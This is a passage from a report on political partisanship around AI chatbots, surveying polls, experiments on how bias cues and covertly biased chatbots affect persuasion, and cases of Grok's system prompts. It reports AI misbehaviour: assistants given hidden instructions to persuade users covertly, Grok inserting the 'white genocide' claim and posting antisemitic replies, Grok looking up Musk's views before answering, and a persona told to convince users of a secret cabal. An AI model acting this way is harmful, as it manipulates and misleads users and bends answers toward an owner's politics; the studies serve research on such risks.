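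Democrats and Republicans are also about equally familiar with ChatGPT, at 43% and 42% respectively, according to the market research firm EMI Research Solutions. This is only indirect evidence about use, since people can know a product well and still not use it.

But people can use more than one chatbot, so Republicans might keep ChatGPT and turn to Grok for politics. Ordinary surveys include too few users of the smaller products to test this well. Pew found that 8% of adults use Grok and 6% use Claude, but it asked each question of only half its sample, which leaves around 200 Grok users and 150 Claude users. Epoch AI, a research organisation, pooled three survey waves and still had only 221 weekly users of Grok and 201 of Claude. It broke these users down by income. A breakdown by party would have a margin of error of about 7 points even before weighting, which is small enough to detect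 an audience that was 70% Republican but not one that was 54%.

The partisan gap in companies' reputations has widened more clearly than the gap in use. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, people rate companies they know on six dimensions, and Harris combines the ratings into a score. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios also reports widening gaps for Meta, X, Nvidia and TikTok. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

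The OpenAI result is probably real, but the Anthropic one is less informative than it looks. The Harris Poll surveyed 18,523 people from 13 February to 3 March 2026, but only about 325 of them rated each company. Suppose 140 of those were Republicans and 140 were Democrats, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. The margin of error on the gap between the parties would then be about 5 points, so Anthropic could have a modest gap in either direction. Also, only people who had already heard of Anthropic rated it, and the survey may have ended too early to capture the whole dispute.

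Even a large partisan difference in AI use wouldn't necessarily be political. *The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup's panel of American workers, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans frequently used AI at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for education, and Republicans' use was slightly higher after the researchers also accounted for occupation and industry. Democrats more often have jobs where people use AI.

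British figures also warrant caution. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports that Labour supporters are more likely to use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude than supporters of any other major party. Two-thirds of all voters had used such tools, compared with 82% of those under 35. A party with younger supporters would therefore have a higher share of AI users even if politics did not influence anyone's choice.

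Social media users can divide by party quickly once they start. Pew surveyed more than 5,000 Americans in 2023 and again in 2025, and Baltimore Fishbowl reports that X went from being more popular with Democrats to being more popular with Republicans. X has a famous owner with open political commitments, and its users can see one another's posts. Neither is true of most chatbots, which may be why their users have been slower to divide. Grok has the same owner as X, so it is the chatbot most likely to develop a partisan audience first.

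### Whether platforms censor political views

In the AP-NORC survey, 42% of respondents got information about the government from social media at least once a day, more than from any other source, but only 12% trusted such information a great deal or quite a bit.

The longest series on political fairness comes from Pew, which has asked since 2018 how likely it is that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints they find objectionable. That year 72% of adults thought it likely, including 85% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats, according to Fortune's *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views* (2018). In 2020 the total was almost the same, at 73%, but Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) reports 90% for Republicans and 59% for Democrats, which widened the gap between the parties from 23 points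 to 31.

VentureBeat reports that only 19% of Democrats considered censorship very likely, while 40% considered it somewhat likely. Combining the two answers makes the parties look closer than they were.

Pew also asked which side the major technology companies favour, and partisans disagreed more sharply on this question. In 2018, 64% of Republicans said the companies supported liberal views over conservative ones, while only 16% of Democrats said they favoured conservatives. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints* (2020) found that Republicans were still far more likely than Democrats to see a liberal tilt in 2020. Both surveys predate Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, so they are a poor guide to what Democrats think now.

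By 2024, 83% of adults thought censorship likely, 6 points more than in the previous survey, according to MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something*. PR Daily's *By the Numbers* describes growth in both parties. Republicans make up slightly under half of adults, and 90% of them already held the belief in 2020, so even unanimity among them would have added only about 5 points to the total. The total has risen by 10 points since 2020, so at least half of the increase came from other people, presumably mostly Democrats, and the gap between the parties has probably narrowed.

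The share of Democrats who said social media companies have too much power and influence in politics rose from 63% in 2020 to 74% in 2024. The Republican share stayed at about 84%, so the partisan gap shrank from roughly 21 points to 10.

Musk's purchase of Twitter may have contributed to the 10-point rise. He completed it in October 2022, between Pew's 2022 and 2024 surveys, and Democrats who had seen the company as friendly or neutral now saw one whose owner criticised them. But about 4 of the 10 points came before the sale, and Pew asked about social media sites in general, so the series can't isolate the effect of one platform. Republicans may also be thinking of suspended conservative accounts and Democrats of journalists whom Musk banned, and both answers would count towards the 83%.

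The word "censor" also suggests removing posts, while the experiments and audits of X's feed mostly measured how posts are ranked. Ranking can favour conservatives even if moderators remove more conservative posts. Republicans can therefore believe that platforms censor the right without contradicting the evidence that X's algorithm amplified right-leaning content.

The 2024 survey predates Meta's changes of January 2025, when the company ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on political speech. Mark Zuckerberg presented these changes as a return to free expression, which many Republicans had demanded. Republicans' suspicion should have declined since then if it depended mainly on moderation policy, but the changes may have made little difference if it reflected a broader distrust of technology companies. The improved reputation of these companies among Republicans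 in the Harris data suggests that some of that distrust has eased.

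## Experiments on bias, trust and persuasion in chatbot conversations

Surveys measure how many people distrust chatbots, but they don't show whether suspecting a chatbot of political bias makes someone resist its arguments. To test that, researchers have to create the suspicion, or the bias itself, for only some participants. Several teams have done so since 2024, mostly with Americans.

Chatbots can persuade people about politics when nobody mentions bias. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and found that post-training and prompting can make a model considerably more persuasive.

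### Telling people that ChatGPT is against their party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much of this influence remains after an accusation of partisanship. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked Americans to choose between two statements on each of six economic topics. One statement reflected the consensus among academic economists, and the other was a common misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Of those who answered, 93% held at least one misconception. The main experiment had 2,144 participants.

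Each of them discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, for three rounds. The model had instructions to win the person over to the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The undirected-bias group read that companies try to reduce bias but no system is perfectly neutral, and that answers are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
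- The light-cue group read that ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party's side, and that its answers might too.
- The strong-cue group read a similar message with added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised the Democratic Party.

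After the conversation, participants again rated their agreement with the misconception on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the light cue and 0.86 after the strong one. Relative to the control group, the strong cue reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and the light cue by 23% (9% to 35%). The difference between the two cues could easily be due to chance, so the material about Altman may have added little to the effect of the claim about training data.

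The cue also made people less likely to change their minds completely. Among those who had strongly agreed with their misconception, 34.4% of the control group abandoned it altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong cue.

The 28% figure may be too low. Every group had a conversation, so the experiment didn't measure how much agreement would have fallen without one. The researchers selected people who had just endorsed a misconception, and some of them would probably have endorsed it less firmly the second time anyway. If that accounted for 0.20 of the 1.20 points, the conversation would have moved the control group by 1.00 points, and the strong cue would have removed 34% of that, leaving most of the persuasion intact.

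An accusation of bias apparently doesn't have to be well founded to make a chatbot less persuasive. Reading a cue that ChatGPT's training data leans right made Democrats harder to persuade, although most tests place its answers left of centre. The cue's estimated effect was larger among Democrats than among Republicans, though that difference could be chance. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among people who saw either cue, the parties did not differ detectably on this.

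The undirected message had no detectable effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison estimate that it reduced persuasion by 0.03 points, but given the margin of error, the reduction could be as large as about 0.2 points, a sixth of the change in the control group.

A general warning can reduce persuasion without accusing the chatbot of partisan bias. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt LLMs to manipulate users, and that LLMs may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or another political issue with Grok 4.5, and the chatbot tried to change their minds. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 46% (33% to 58%) and did not detectably reduce trust in AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*,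 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) also roughly halved persuasion in Britain by showing people the chatbot's instructions.

The undirected message probably had so little effect because of its wording. It mentioned diverse training data and companies' efforts to reduce bias, so it may have reassured people as much as it warned them, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning gave people a reason to suspect a motive.

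That warning removed a larger percentage of the persuasion than the partisan cue did, but fewer points, so it wasn't necessarily stronger. On a 100-point scale, unwarned participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments moved only 8.4 points, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group moved the equivalent of 30. The strong cue reduced persuasion by about 8.5 points, and Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced it by about 2.

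### What people did after the warning

Someone who thinks a chatbot is hostile might stop paying attention, brush its arguments aside or argue back. To find out which, DiGiuseppe and Robison analysed 2,010 of the conversations. They had another LLM read the transcripts in pairs and decide which person was more argumentative, with about 60 comparisons for each transcript. In a separate run, it judged which person was more dismissive. A statistical model then turned these choices into a score for each person. If two people have scores *a* and *b*, the model gives

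probability that the judge picks the first person = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Someone who scores one unit higher than another person should therefore win about 73% of their comparisons.

People who saw the strong cue wrote more and argued more than the control group. They showed little sign of being more dismissive, although dismissive replies were rare and so harder to measure. The extra arguing fits the theory of motivated reasoning, in which people defend a partisan loyalty by looking for counterarguments. But it doesn't prove that arguing protected their beliefs, because someone who finds a chatbot unconvincing will also have more to argue about.

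The cue had less effect on general attitudes to AI. It lowered trust in chatbots to give reliable information by 0.10 SD, compared with its 0.22 SD effect on the economic belief. Willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's opinions fell by 0.20 SD, and people rated its arguments 0.31 SD less persuasive. The supposed bias seems to have mainly lowered people's opinion of the political conversation they had just had. This may help explain why Republicans can see more slant in chatbots than Democrats do but report slightly more trust in AI.

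### Checking headlines with a chatbot from the other side

A chatbot's sources can also reveal its political leaning, as might happen with a fact-checker run by a partisan news company. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One had instructions to reflect left-leaning views and could search only left-leaning news outlets, while the other had the equivalent instructions and limits for the right. Both also had to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible.

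The researchers listed typical sources for each chatbot, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and marked the sources in each answer in blue or red. They never told participants which way a chatbot leaned, but most participants worked it out.

The 705 participants each rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were false, and half favoured one party and half the other. Participants then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. In one study, 412 people used each chatbot for four headlines, in random order. In the other, 293 people chose a chatbot and used it for all eight.

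| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, used both chatbots | Average change in trust, chose one |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A political mismatch between the user and the chatbot made no detectable difference to how far trust in false headlines fell. For true headlines it mattered only when the headline itself suited the other side. He and colleagues placed participants, chatbots and headlines on a seven-point scale from left to right. Among people who used both chatbots, each extra step between the user and the chatbot changed the gain in trust by an estimated

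0.099 − 0.051 × (steps between the user and the headline)

For a strong conservative reading a true headline that flatters the Democrats, four steps from their own politics, each further step of political distance from the chatbot reduced the gain by about 0.1 points. This is modest compared with the average gain of 0.93. When the headline was closer to the user's politics, the researchers found no reliable difference between chatbots.

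The result seems more encouraging than the effect of the out-party cue, but the tasks differ. A headline is usually true or false, and these chatbots gave a verdict with sources, whereas policies such as rent control or tax cuts are more open to debate. He and colleagues also hinted at the chatbot's leaning without saying that it might distort the answer. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. It also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from rating them a second time.

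People may seldom consult a chatbot from the other side if they have a choice. In the experiment, 88.8% of liberals who could choose picked the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives who could choose picked the right-leaning one. The list of outlets was almost the only difference they could see between the chatbots. Outside the experiment, most chatbot users in both parties use ChatGPT, but they are choosing between products that differ in many ways.

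If people choose chatbots by party, the accuracy of the information they get could also differ. The right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80–86% of true headlines, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning one. The outlets the right-leaning chatbot could search may explain the gap.

### Chatbots that speak for a party

In September 2025, for *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans choose a political issue, write down their position and discuss it with GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke explicitly as a member of either the participant's own party or the other one. The researchers separately varied whether it agreed with the participant, so some people talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, or one from their own party that didn't.

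The table compares each version with the least surprising one, a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them. Affective polarization, based here on 0-to-100 warmth ratings for each party, averaged 47.5 points at the start.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Satisfaction (five-point scale) | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
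| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

Both chatbot versions that defied expectations reduced polarization. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot from the other party felt warmer towards that party, while those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party mostly felt colder towards their own, which is less clearly an improvement. The effect of a disagreeing chatbot from the other party is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

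None of the conversations detectably made participants' own opinions on the issue more moderate or more extreme. Feelings about a party and beliefs about a policy can evidently change independently, so we can infer little about how an out-party cue affects partisan hostility from the loss of persuasion that follows it.

When Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, the differences in affective polarization had disappeared, but people whose own side had disagreed with them still saw a larger distance between their position and their party's. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes a similar immediate effect: 500 people rated the other party 4.3 points warmer after ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that answered as a typical member of that party.

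The trust results are exploratory. Disagreement alone can't explain them, because a chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with participants reduced trust almost as much as one from their own party that disagreed, and an opposing chatbot that disagreed reduced it the least of the three. Participants seem to have distrusted a chatbot whose opinions didn't match its party. That would be a problem for a company hoping to reduce hostility with an openly partisan chatbot, since users most trusted and enjoyed the version that told them what they expected to hear.

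### Bias that nobody mentions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without hinting that it might be political. They created the bias by adding hidden instructions to each message. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and much weaker model than those in the other experiments.

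In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. Conservatives usually support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. The table converts Fisher and colleagues' estimates into odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that opinions moved further in the conservative direction than with the neutral chatbot, and a ratio below 1 means that they moved further in the liberal direction.

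| Participants and topic | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, topic with conservative support | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Republicans, topic with conservative support | 0.45 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Democrats, topic with liberal support | 1.0 (not significant) | 4.2 |
| Republicans, topic with liberal support | 1.2 (not significant) | 4.1 |

In three of the four cases where the chatbot leaned against the participant's party, it moved opinions significantly in the direction of its bias. The exception was Republicans with a liberal chatbot on a topic that liberals support. The researchers suspect a ceiling effect, because even the neutral chatbot moved both parties in the liberal direction on those topics. That shift could reflect the model's default lean, or a plain description of a wildlife law may make the law sound appealing.

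In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They showed the chatbot a draft budget, discussed it and submitted a final one. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Of 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot, 12 were statistically significant.

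The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as security for the conservative version and fairness for the liberal one. The small tilt that Princeton researchers found in ChatGPT's personalised answers also seemed to be a matter of emphasis, but Fisher and colleagues' chatbots were far more partisan. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the statements, the conservative one on 6% and the liberal one on none.

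Only 54% of people who used a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. Those who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as those who didn't.

#### Eight weeks with a covertly biased assistant

Fisher and colleagues asked people to discuss the topics on which the chatbot was biased, and measured their opinions immediately afterward. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose assistant on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks, and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

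One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only briefly and where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of these groups ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on basic income, the covert instruction would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

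The difference is partly because the assistant had few chances to persuade people. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered a mention, even after the researchers added app features that encouraged talk about economics. Adjusting for people who never received an argument raises the covert effect only to 0.068 SD, so the brief mentions must also have been fairly weak.

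The tenfold gap is somewhat misleading because Velez and colleagues measured opinions right after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert mention. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. This estimate is less reliable than the full comparison because the subgroup depends on what people chose to talk about, but it suggests that some of the influence had worn off by the time of the survey.

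Users partly noticed the bias. They rated the covertly biased assistant 0.12 SD more biased than the ordinary one and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, although they trusted the two about equally. A company that wanted more influence would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and would risk losing more users.

### How the designs differ

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What participants knew | Model | Last measurement |
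|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | A message before the conversation | ChatGPT might be biased against their party | GPT-4.1 | Immediately afterwards |
| He and colleagues | The chatbot's sources and political instructions | Typical news outlets it used | GPT-5.1 | Immediately after each headline |
| Kim and colleagues | The party it spoke for and whether it agreed | The party it spoke for | GPT-4.1 | At least four weeks later |
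| Fisher and colleagues | Hidden political instructions | Nothing about bias | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Immediately afterwards |
| Velez and colleagues | Hidden instructions on one policy | They might encounter persuasive information | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | End of the eight weeks |

DiGiuseppe and Robison gave the chatbot the same instructions in every group, so they measured the effect of an accusation, while Fisher and colleagues measured the effect of bias without one. The experiment by He and colleagues changed the chatbot's politics and the visible signs of them together, so it can't separate their effects.

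Because the effects on opinion in Fisher and colleagues' experiment were small, it would be hard to tell whether they differed between people who noticed the bias and people who didn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison calculated that they needed about 500 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a 25% loss of persuasion. Fisher and colleagues had only about 200 people using biased chatbots, divided between two parties and two kinds of bias. They also couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias, and the people who did may have received the most one-sided answers. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that an advance warning reduces persuasion. A warning may also work better than noticing the bias later, because people who are warned can start arguing from the first message.

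The two experiments on hidden bias are also compatible. Before the main part of their study, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with an assistant that was either balanced or covertly biased in favour of social media. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Covert bias can evidently have a lasting effect when users are already discussing the subject. But such conversations may be uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

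Velez and colleagues also tested only one policy. A general left or right lean could affect a model's answers on many subjects, so it would have more chances to influence people and outside auditors would have more chances to detect it. Nobody has measured how an out-party cue affects people over weeks of ordinary use, when they might forget the accusation or start seeing bias in every answer.

Whether extra suspicion helps users depends on what the chatbot tells them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot defended the economists' consensus, so people who resisted it kept more of their misconceptions. The same resistance would have helped people talking to Fisher and colleagues' biased chatbots. Users can't always tell when suspicion is warranted, even when they can inspect sources and ask unlimited questions. In the headline experiment, wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines about as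 much as correct verdicts raised it.

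## Cases in which hidden instructions or ranking code became public

Users who suspect that a chatbot is biased normally can't read its instructions, but some chatbots' instructions have become public, as has part of the code that ranked posts on Twitter. Most of the known cases involve Grok. xAI edited Grok's system prompt often, and some edits led to obvious changes in its answers, but the company also made its prompts easier for the public to read than most competitors did. The cases therefore don't show that xAI interferes with its chatbot more than other companies do, because similar edits elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

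### Sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI didn't hide the prompt from users, and several posted the line on X.

Grok had told some users that Musk "spreads lies", but while the instruction was in place it stopped naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, asked Grok the same kind of question, apparently after xAI had removed the instruction, and it answered that Musk amplifies disinformation. The instruction seems to have suppressed Grok's usual answer only while it was in place.

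Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk wasn't involved. Even if all of this is true, one fairly new employee could change how Grok discussed the president without anyone's approval.

Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the benefit of keeping prompts open. That seems fair, since users found the line quickly. But the line was unusually easy to recognise because it named two people and told the model to ignore their critics. Users might well have overlooked a vaguer instruction with a similar effect, such as one to treat accusations against public figures with caution.

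### The "white genocide" replies, May 2025

xAI never released the exact wording behind its next scandal. It said only that someone had changed the prompt to make Grok "provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok gave users its own version, which *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes. In that version, the prompt told it to accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real and to bring it up even in answer to unrelated questions. This fits what happened but is weak evidence of the wording, because LLMs often make things up, including about their own instructions.

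The change became apparent on 14 May 2025, when for several hours Grok repeatedly brought up the unfounded claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that it did so when users asked about a streaming service's new name, cuts to Medicaid and a baseball player's salary. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often posts about violence against white people there, and the Trump administration had admitted dozens of white South Africans as refugees that week.

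Late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. It said someone had bypassed its review process but did not name the person. The company promised to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

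The published prompt itself soon drew criticism. It told Grok to be "extremely sceptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Around the same time, Grok told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI called this a programming error, but Dave Lee argues in a Bloomberg column, which TechCentral republished, that Grok was simply following its instructions.

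Lee could be right, because the instruction doesn't distinguish between a disputed news report and one of the best-documented events in history. But a single reply can't establish the cause. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI didn't say whether the reply was connected to the unauthorised change. Nobody seems to have published a test that asks the same question many times with and without the instruction.

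### The antisemitic posts, July 2025

Around 6 July 2025, xAI added two instructions to the Grok prompt it had published on GitHub. Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and it was not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply from the same period in which Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

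On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic replies on X, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze Grok's account that evening, although users could still talk to it privately. The company also temporarily withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

xAI's apology a few days later blamed a different text. In the statement, which The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* (2025) quotes, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that they were active for 16 hours and described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update also made Grok more likely to echo other users' posts, including extremist ones.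 xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

The old instructions had never appeared on GitHub, although xAI had promised transparency less than two months earlier. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about system prompts, initially suspected that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness were to blame. After xAI's apology, he pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts. He also criticised xAI for copying prompts to GitHub by hand instead of updating them automatically.

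The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt alone could explain Grok's behaviour, because a small edit wouldn't push other companies' models into praising Hitler. On this view, the old instructions triggered the behaviour, but xAI's training had left Grok unusually prone to it. The extremist posts in its input may also have contributed. Bicking's argument is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same instructions and posts to several companies' models.

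### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. In this case no instruction came to light. Users could see the model's searches, one of which looked for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

Journalists at the news agency AFP got similar results, which SpaceDaily published. When they asked Grok for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it read Musk's posts first. When they asked about the New York mayoral election, it consulted polls and then Musk's posts, and noted that the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani's proposed minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". But for most questions, Grok didn't mention Musk.

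xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that it knew xAI had built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, records a related fix. Asked for its surname, Grok had searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and adopted the name, so xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

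If xAI's explanation is correct, a model can favour its owner's views without being told to, and publishing the prompt wouldn't reveal this. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) makes a broader point about safety, that written instructions show what a developer intended but not how the system performs. A company can also steer a model deliberately without written instructions. In 2024, Anthropic amplified the parts of a Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in answer to all sorts of questions. Someone could in principle do the same with a political idea, and the prompt wouldn't show it.

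### The persona prompts, August 2025

Grok also offers personas, or characters users can choose to talk to. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several of them, including a therapist and a romantic anime character. A conspiracy theorist persona had instructions to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world.

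OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, lists press coverage from 18 August onwards but no response from xAI. The articles it summarises differ on whether the personas had already caused harm or only could.

This leak reveals little about Grok's default political slant, since the instructions applied to a conspiracy theorist character, and users who choose that character presumably expect conspiracy theories. The persona prompt is still a useful comparison with the other cases because it specified what the model should believe and how hard it should argue for it, whereas most of Grok's regular instructions were much vaguer.

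### How far the prompts moved Grok's answers

In September 2025, the New York Times published a test of how Grok's successive system prompts had affected its answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using each of the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They could probably do this only because xAI had published those prompts.

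| Prompt version, 2025 | Main instruction or change | What the Times found |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Don't defer blindly to mainstream authority or media | Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction | Answers moved left, and Grok called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
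| 11 July | Be more independent and don't blindly trust mainstream media | Over half the answers had moved right, and Grok said there were only two genders |

Under the 11 July prompt, about a third of the answers also moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. xAI presumably didn't want this effect. The rightward shifts were mainly on government and the economy. At least 21 of the 41 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, so at most about six didn't move. On 15 July, xAI brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

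Some changes came soon after complaints from Musk. In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. The July answer about the left concerned the number of incidents, so it didn't strictly contradict the earlier one, but it gave readers a very different impression. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, describes another example from the Times investigation. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and it changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

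The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the public chatbot's tilt. However, xAI released Grok 4 during the same week, which could have affected the comparison if the Times didn't use the same model throughout. The prompts' influence may also help explain why Grok still leaned left in the Washington Post's 2026 test, which used the Post's own system prompt.

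The leftward shifts probably happened because the instructions were vague. An instruction to distrust mainstream media doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model has to infer from its training what a writer with that attitude would say. People who distrust the media can be conservative, libertarian or far left. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk also blamed the training data, complaining that the internet has far more bad left-wing writing than bad right-wing writing, and not much in the middle.

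heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* interprets the mixed result as a sign of how hard it is to give a chatbot a chosen political orientation. That is true of short, general instructions, but more explicit ones work better, as in Fisher and colleagues' experiment with hidden partisan instructions. The unauthorised edit in May was so effective that Grok applied it to baseball. xAI could probably have moved Grok's answers on abortion to the right by telling it what to say about abortion, but a reader of the published prompt would have spotted that immediately.

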